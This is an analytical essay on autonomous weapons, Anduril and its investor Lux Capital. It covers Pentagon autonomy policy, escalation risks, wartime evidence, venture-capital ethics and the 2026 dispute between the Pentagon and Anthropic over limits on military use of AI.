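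Lattice first identifies and tracks objects. According to a critical account of the company in Mind Matters (2025), it can also assign drones and vehicles to tasks without human intervention. *How AI Is Changing Warfare*, an interview with Schimpf published by Anduril investor a16z, presents AI mainly as a way to sort battlefield data so that people can make better decisions. Both descriptions can be true of the same software, but a person's decision still depends on what the software shows. An operator who sees a bus labeled as a missile launcher may approve an attack on the bus.

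Roadrunner, the reusable interceptor, can circle until, in Schimpf's words, "you decide you want to engage a threat". Crews can therefore launch it before they are sure, which gives them more time to decide. Reusing interceptors also saves money. If a crew sends two Roadrunners after a drone and the first one hits, the second can return, so at a hit rate of 70 percent the crew would use up 1.3 interceptors per target on average instead of 2.

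Fury, the autonomous fighter, involves harder choices. Schimpf said its software has to manage hundreds of decisions, including how to avoid detection, where to point the sensors and how to get into the best position for a shot. The Air Force wants such aircraft to fly with crewed jets. Frank Kendall, then the Air Force secretary, said in 2024 that people would always oversee the use of weapons. In that arrangement, a person chooses the mission and authorizes the attack, and the software does most of the flying and maneuvering in between.

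Mind Matters reports that Roadrunner, Fury and the Dive XL submarine can all enter combat without human direction. A commander could still require approval for each shot, but that requirement would be a rule or a software setting, which the military could change in wartime much faster than it could redesign an aircraft.

### Pentagon policy and the UN talks

American policy does not require a human in the loop. Pentagon Directive 3000.09, as issued in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation. A commander might meet the standard by choosing the area, time limit and type of target, then letting the weapon find targets within those limits.

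Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before the military uses them. The weapons need realistic testing, and they must stop or request instructions if they cannot finish an attack within the limits the commander set. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need.

One exemption from the reviews covers systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or saturating attacks, if a person supervises them and they fire only at objects such as missiles and drones. Wolfe's ship would qualify and a Roadrunner battery protecting a base might, but an uncrewed fighter that chose its own targets over enemy territory would not.

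International rules are less developed. Countries have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Moulton was wrong to tell the 2023 hearing that there had been no international effort to control AI weapons, though the talks had achieved little. Many governments favor banning weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and regulating the rest. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for more talks, with Russia among the three opponents.

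The Geneva group works by consensus, so a single military power can block an agreement. The group had until 2026 to draft elements of a possible agreement for a review conference that November, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had asked for a binding treaty by the end of 2026. No such treaty is in force. A new protocol to the convention takes effect six months after 20 countries accept it, so one adopted at the November conference could not bind any country before mid-2027.

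Speakers at Wolfe's hearing disagreed about whether talks with China were worthwhile. William Evanina, a former head of American counterintelligence, called it naive to expect any agreement with the Communist Party. Representative Carlos Gimenez argued that the United States could deter Chinese AI weapons only by staying dominant in AI. Gorman doubted that any American lead would be large enough to remove the threat, and proposed that allied countries write rules first. Her proposal does not depend on trusting China, but if China ignored the rules, they would restrain only the countries that adopted them.

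### Speed and escalation

Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who helped write the Pentagon's first directive on autonomous weapons, argues in *Army of None* (2018) that competition for speed could push people out of firing decisions. Each side might prefer to keep human approval, but if a person takes ten seconds to approve a shot and the enemy's software takes one second, the slower side may lose before it fires. Each side then automates because it expects the other to, leaving both with less control than they wanted.

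Scharre also worries about a "flash war", in which opposing militaries' drones might react to each other's moves and turn a minor encounter into a battle before any leader understood what had happened. Trading programs interacted in a similar way on May 6, 2010, when they helped drive the Dow Jones index down by about 9 percent before it quickly recovered. Stock exchanges can halt trading when prices fall too fast, but two hostile militaries have no shared authority that can halt the fighting.

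Nobody has observed a flash war, so the evidence comes from accidents and wargames. The RAND Corporation's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a wargame in which the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. A wargame can show how such escalation might happen, but not how likely it is.

Defenders of autonomy can point to automatic weapons that have been used for decades without starting a war. Since about 1980, the Navy has used guns that can fire at incoming missiles without a person approving each shot, because the crew often wouldn't have time to do so before being hit. However, these guns protect a small area and shoot at objects that are already approaching. Armed drones patrolling near a disputed border could misidentify objects or situations in many more ways.

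Human approval does not guarantee safety. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado jet for an enemy missile. Its crew had seconds to decide and approved the shot, which killed both airmen. A person with little time and no independent information provides little check on the machine. The incident supports Stephens's claim that better sensors can save lives, but a promise to keep a human in the loop offers little protection unless that person can realistically refuse.

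Technology may also relieve some of the pressure for autonomy. Both armies in Ukraine fly drones that trail a thin fiber-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot disrupt, so the operator keeps control until impact. The cable limits range and can snag, so it would not work for a fighter jet, but it shows that militaries can sometimes counter jamming without letting software choose the target.

### Cheaper wars

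A leader who risks only machines may use force more readily. Erik Lin-Greenberg tested this in *Wargame of Drones* (2022) by running wargames with national-security professionals. Players were more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft on risky missions, but they also retaliated less when the other side shot down a drone.

An incident in June 2019 fits both findings. Iran shot down an American surveillance drone near its coast. President Trump approved a strike in response and then canceled it, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. He would have found it much harder to hold back if a pilot had died.

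Amy Zegart argues in *Cheap Fights, Credible Threats* (2020) that a country whose cheap weapons let it keep fighting with few casualties may make more believable threats, and so may need to fight less. A threat deters only if the enemy believes it, and enemies often doubt that a democracy will accept heavy casualties for long. Her argument works best when only one side has these weapons. If both do, each can believe that it will outlast the other, and neither has a strong reason to back down.

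### Evidence from Ukraine, the Red Sea and Iran

Ukraine provides the clearest evidence that cheap uncrewed weapons are useful. Its low-cost explosive boats sank several Russian warships and helped drive the Black Sea Fleet away from Ukraine's coast. Schimpf overstated their effect when he said they had destroyed a third of the fleet and made the rest useless, because cruise missiles sank the flagship *Moskva* in 2022 and wrecked a submarine in dry dock the next year. He also called tanks irrelevant, although both armies still use them.

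Schimpf counted about 8,000 Russian Shaheds in two years. By July 2025, Russia was launching more than 6,000 long-range drones in a month, many of them decoys, according to Ukraine's air force. Discussing the war in Douthat's interview *Our Military Is Built for the Wrong Century*, Anduril's president, Christian Brose, said that Americans tend to treat the future of war as ten years away, when it has been unfolding for years. These numbers support his point, but they don't show that drones deter, since neither country has stopped fighting because of the other's drones.

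The fighting in the Red Sea only partly supports Wolfe's arithmetic. From late 2023, the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement that controls much of Yemen, attacked shipping with drones and missiles. In the first 15 months, the US Navy fired about 200 SM-2 and SM-6 interceptors, along with other missiles and 160 rounds from its ships' guns. The Houthis spent far less, but they did not hit an American warship because they never fired enough at once to exhaust a ship's defenses. Their attacks did drive much of the world's container traffic away from the Suez Canal. American firepower failed to deter them from attacking merchant ships, and they sank two more in July 2025, two months after a truce ended a heavy American bombing campaign.

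Iran is the hardest case for Schimpf's theory, because it had built roughly the kind of force he recommends. It owned thousands of missiles and drones, many of them cheap, and had dispersed and hidden a large share. In April 2024 it fired more than 300 at Israel, and Israel and its allies stopped nearly all of them. Iran's arsenal did not prevent Israel from attacking it in June 2025, or the United States and Israel from attacking it together in February 2026.

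In the second war, Iran struck back at Israel, American bases and Gulf states, and the defenders used up interceptors that take years to replace. American forces also used a cheap attack drone modeled on Iran's Shahed and made by the Arizona company SpektreWorks. Both sides therefore found cheap, expendable weapons worth using in a war that their weapons had failed to deter.

It is much easier to show that a weapon is useful than that it deters, because observers can count sunk ships and spent interceptors but not attacks that never happened. Studying wars also biases the sample, because every war is a case in which deterrence failed. Iran's missiles, for example, may have prevented earlier attacks that nobody knows about.

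Schimpf and Wolfe care most about Taiwan, and that case has the same problem. Anduril has sold attack drones to Taiwan, and China responded by sanctioning the company and some of its executives. Schimpf took the sanctions to mean that Anduril was "doing something right". They show that Beijing objected to the sale, but it objects to American arms sales to Taiwan in general. China has not invaded Taiwan, but it had not invaded before Anduril existed either.

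## Ethical objections to private investment in weapons

### Profit from war

Critics have long objected that investors in weapons companies can profit when other people fight. Elke Schwarz (2025), who studies military AI at Queen Mary University of London, adds in *From blitzkrieg to blitzscaling* that a venture fund can profit even if no war comes. The fund gains from exaggerating threats because its startups become more valuable as soon as governments and other investors believe that a war is likely, and it may sell its shares before anyone learns whether they were right.

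Her main example is China. In 2021 a national commission on AI urged the government to buy new technology faster, in a report that mentioned China 604 times. The commission's chair, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, also invests in military startups. One Anduril team uses the slogan "China 27", meaning that it ignores any weapon that would not be ready for a war with China by 2027.

Most of Schwarz's criticism concerns the venture industry as a whole, but she names Lux among the Anduril backers "hoping to capitalise on the current conflict landscapes". She gives no separate evidence about Lux's motives.

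Wolfe wrote in Lux Capital's announcement of the Anduril stake that the virtue of a strong defense is ultimately moral, "to help reduce human suffering". He told Calcalist that some of Lux's limited partners see Israeli defense technology as meaningful in the way cancer research is. On this view, refusing to invest also harms soldiers, who go into combat with worse equipment, and the civilians they fail to protect.

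Wolfe's reply concerns whether weapons do good, which depends on how governments use them. It doesn't resolve the conflict of interest, since an investor can sincerely believe in a threat and still overstate it. But a conflict of interest doesn't make a warning false. Lux backed Anduril five years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and The Information observed that the invasion made Wolfe look prescient. Schwarz concedes that some of the industry's predictions may come true. Her objection is strongest as a reason for governments to get their threat assessments from people who have no financial stake in weapons companies.

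### Pressure for fast growth

Schwarz begins her second argument by citing an estimate that 6 percent of venture deals produce 60 percent of the returns. On that estimate, to triple its money, a $100 million fund that invested $5 million in each of 20 companies would need one of them to return about $180 million, or 36 times the fund's investment in it.

Selling the company to a prime contractor would rarely raise that much. Schwarz quotes an industry rule of thumb that a software company can sell for a multiple of 10 or 15, while a defense company usually gets 1 or 2, because a prime's stock suffers when it pays a higher multiple than the one it trades at. A defense startup therefore has to grow large enough to go public. It must also show progress at each funding round, every 12 to 18 months, but the Pentagon has often taken 18 to 24 months to finalize a contract.

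Schwarz argues that investors respond by pushing the Pentagon to work at their speed, with more tolerance for failure and less oversight. She expects flawed AI weapons to reach the battlefield and harm civilians as a result. In *The War Over Defense Tech*, Glickman (2025) names Anduril and Palantir and calls such companies "instruments of financialization" that are better at producing short-term profits than durable military systems.

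Purchasing rules have loosened. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* traces the growth of Other Transaction agreements, which standard federal contracting regulations do not cover. The Pentagon made about 1,700 such awards in 2019 and 7,400 in 2024, when they were worth $18 billion. Since 2016, a company with a successful prototype has been able to move to production under one of these agreements without a new competition. The Pentagon sends Congress a yearly list of the agreements but does not publish it. Its inspector general found in 2021 and 2022 that the department did not know how many it had. Frank Kendall, who encouraged some use of these agreements when he oversaw Pentagon purchasing, warned of corruption and of contracts too poorly written to enforce.

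Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has openly said he wants to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk", meaning that a bad purchase may do less harm than sending soldiers to fight without the equipment. Wolfe's complaints about delay rest on the same reasoning. Lux has held Anduril shares since 2017, so it has not rushed to sell. However, a venture firm can benefit from a higher valuation without selling, because it helps the firm raise its next fund, on which it charges fees.

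Anduril's Altius drones failed when Ukrainian soldiers used them in combat, which is consistent with the warning about hurried deployment. But Ukraine had its own urgent reasons to accept unproven weapons. Schwarz presents harm to civilians as a likely effect of venture funding but documents no case in which an investor pushed a company to deliver a weapon before it was ready.

### Influence over policy

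Schwarz also names Lux as one of 13 companies that wrote to Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin in June 2023. The signatories, who included Anduril, General Catalyst and Founders Fund, asked him to modernize the department, align capital markets more closely with its goals and give technology companies more reasons to work with it. They also asked for a bridge fund for technologies that had passed a demonstration. Such a fund would help startups survive until their first large contract, so Lux was recommending a policy that could benefit companies it had invested in.

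A month later Wolfe testified in favor of the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital. Senator Elizabeth Warren had that same month criticized the office, though not Wolfe, warning that its closeness to private investment firms created "clear conflicts" of interest.

Lux has also recruited people who know the government from the inside:

- General Tony Thomas, whom Wolfe briefed at the Pentagon in 2019, joined as a venture partner the following year.
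- James Geurts, a former assistant secretary of the Navy, became a venture adviser. He praised Wolfe to The Information for showing "a lot of personal courage" by investing in defense before it was fashionable.
- Brett McGurk coordinated the campaign against the Islamic State and later advised President Biden on the Middle East. He is now an adviser to Lux.

More than 50 former Pentagon officials work for venture firms, according to Schwarz, and many use their standing to press for more spending on new technology. An official who hopes for such a job may also favor a potential employer while still in office. The order of events in Thomas's case does not show that he did so. Investors also have legitimate reasons to hire former officials, who know what troops need and how the Pentagon buys it.

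Wolfe treats generals' interest in working for Anduril as vindication. He told Calcalist that generals laughed when Palmer Luckey walked into a defense forum in a Hawaiian shirt and sandals, and that many of them have since sent their résumés to Anduril. A critic could use the same anecdote to support the objection to military officers taking jobs with defense contractors.

People also move from defense companies into government. Michael Obadal, a former senior director at Anduril, became under secretary of the Army in 2025, and in March 2026 the Army signed an agreement with Anduril worth up to $20 billion. Obadal's position creates an obvious conflict of interest to manage, but it is not evidence that he influenced the agreement.

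The new defense companies are spending more on lobbying. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists examined nine AI companies with Pentagon business and found that their defense lobbying had risen from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade. The five largest prime contractors still spend far more on political influence. This supports the startups' claim that they need lobbyists to compete, though taxpayers gain little if the startups become as good at influencing the government as the prime contractors are.

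### Surveillance at the border

Anduril's towers for US Customs and Border Protection combine radar and cameras with software that picks out people and vehicles and alerts agents. The towers now have their own program of record, and Anduril's *Lobbying Report* (2026) lists the program's funding among the subjects the company raised with Congress and the Department of Homeland Security.

Immigrant-rights groups such as Mijente, which has campaigned against Anduril, object that this technology treats migrants as a military threat. They also argue that surveillance pushes people onto more remote and dangerous routes. Samuel Chambers and colleagues found some support for this in *Mortality, Surveillance and the Tertiary "Funnel Effect" on the U.S.-Mexico Border* (2019). In southern Arizona, the location of surveillance towers correlated with the routes migrants took and with where searchers recovered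 human remains. Those towers belonged to an older network built by Boeing, and the correlation does not prove that they caused the deaths. Towers can also help agents find people who need rescue.

In its announcement, Lux praises the immigrants who built the United States but does not mention Anduril's border work. Wolfe's moral argument does not easily apply to that work, because he defends weapons as a way to deter hostile powers and protect soldiers, and a family crossing the desert is not a hostile power or a group of soldiers. A supporter of the border towers would need a different argument, such as a state's right to control its borders. Even if Lux cares only about submarines and missiles, it still faces the issue because it owns shares in the whole company.

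### Investments in wartime Israel

Lux made its first Israeli investment in 2024, after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. Besides Kela, it has backed Majestic Labs, an AI company, and a second defense startup that was still operating in secret when Wolfe spoke to Calcalist.

Wolfe said that Lux had invested in these companies "because they're Israeli", not in spite of it. He described Israel as fighting an existential war and said the world envied its missile defenses after they repelled an Iranian attack. He also expected the technology to be useful in Ukraine, Taiwan and Africa. Wolfe is Jewish, had his bar mitzvah in Jerusalem and has family in Israel.

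Francesca Albanese, the UN special rapporteur on the Palestinian territories, argues in *From Economy of Occupation to Economy of Genocide* (2025) that companies and investors who supply Israel's military are profiting from genocide and must withdraw. The International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and his former defense minister in November 2024 over alleged crimes in Gaza, and a UN commission of inquiry concluded in September 2025 that Israel had committed genocide there. Israel rejects these accusations.

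Wolfe dismissed "disgusting descriptions" of the Israeli military as frequent and exaggerated, but did not answer specific allegations in the interview. His best examples, the Iron Dome and Arrow systems, shoot down incoming rockets and missiles, but they do not justify every military product. A military operating system such as Kela's can support attacks as readily as defense.

The Quincy Institute's *How VC is Busting the Military Industrial Complex* (2024) warns that venture-funded weapons will create demand for battlefields on which to test them. Wolfe advised Israeli startups to work with their own military first and to sell abroad once buyers could see the systems' effect on the battlefield. Testing a weapon in a war already under way is different from wanting a war, and buyers sensibly prefer equipment that works. Still, under this plan combat helps sell the weapons, so the investor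 benefits from a war even if he did not want it.

### Lux's voice in ethical debates

Lux says it wants to join "the ethical conversations" about new technology, which suggests another defense of owning weapons companies. If Lux could influence how customers use Anduril's products, a scrupulous investor might do more good by investing in the company than by staying out.

Lux could support the claim by citing a sale that Anduril refused, a product it changed or a policy it adopted because of Lux's advice. Wolfe gives no such example in his announcement or in his Calcalist interview several years later. Private advice may leave no public trace, so the lack of examples doesn't show that Lux had no effect. Wolfe's known influence on Anduril, in the purchase of Dive Technologies, was commercial.

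Lux's leverage is also limited. An investor without a board seat can persuade the founders but cannot overrule them, and a threat to sell its shares would put little pressure on them while other investors were eager to buy. An investor can use its influence to argue for more sales and fewer limits rather than for restraint.

### Civilian control as a safeguard

Wolfe relies more on limits set by the government. In the announcement, he contrasts the United States with adversaries that do not separate military from civilian affairs. He writes that Congress and the courts control the American military and that public debate precedes decisions to use force. He adds that Lux's partners have seen lawyers who oversee Special Operations forbid actions that would have broken policy, even when those actions would have meant success.

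The anecdote shows that legal advice can constrain soldiers, but Wolfe gives no date, place or other details. This constraint also depends on who holds office. In February 2025 Hegseth removed the top lawyers of the Army and Air Force, saying he did not want them to be roadblocks to the president's orders.

Congress has left many decisions about autonomous weapons to the Pentagon, which can rewrite or waive its own directive on them. Other Transaction agreements give the public less information for judging the Pentagon's purchases. The objection about influence also applies here, because the companies that rely on Congress to set limits lobby it about what to buy. Courts can enforce existing laws, but they usually act after the event and often defer to the executive on military matters.

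### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic fought over whether a supplier may limit how the military uses its products. The Pentagon had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. According to the American Enterprise Institute, a department memo then required AI contracts to permit "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to allow the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth threatened to cancel Anthropic's contracts, label the company a supply-chain risk or compel its cooperation under the Defense Production Act.

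He chose the label on March 3, according to the court order reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. Anthropic was the first American company to receive the label, which barred its products from Defense Department work.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the talks, argued that the government should have the final say over how it uses technology, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) said a company may criticize the government or decline its business, but should not become embedded in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. Luckey also sided with the Pentagon, and said he would have reacted more strongly than it did (Axios, *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic*, 2026).

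In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the two limits, saying they protect democratic values and keep people in charge of lethal force. He wanted Congress to set formal rules because technology was moving faster than the law. In *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, Brianna Rosen of Oxford University likewise argued that the conflict had exposed weaknesses in how governments control the technology.

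The disagreement is partly about how much a limit to "lawful" uses restricts the military. American law does not ban fully autonomous weapons, so a contract that allows all lawful uses largely lets the Pentagon decide what limits to put on them. A supplier may know better than its customer when a product is too unreliable for a task, which is a good reason to refuse that use. It has a weaker claim to decide which reliable weapons a democracy may have.

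Anthropic's investors disagreed about what it should do in its standoff with the Pentagon. Mathews (2026), in *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*, spoke to six of them. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds respected the company's limits but said that America's adversaries faced far fewer constraints. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital thought Anthropic had done the right thing even if it lost money. This disagreement supports the doubt about Lux's ethical voice, because investors in the same company can push it in opposite directions.

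The courts also split. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. By then the government had conceded that the company had no back door into deployed systems and that its models were no riskier than other opaque AI models. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in a case about a separate designation under a different law. The majority held that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing military functions, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, listed it as ongoing in November.

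These rulings concern how the government may treat a supplier that refuses its terms, not whether the supplier was right to refuse. Lux's announcement, written years earlier, supports part of each side's case. Lux trusted public institutions to limit the military, but it also wanted investors to influence how the military uses their companies' products. These positions conflict only when a company goes beyond giving advice and makes following it a condition of sale, as Anthropic did.
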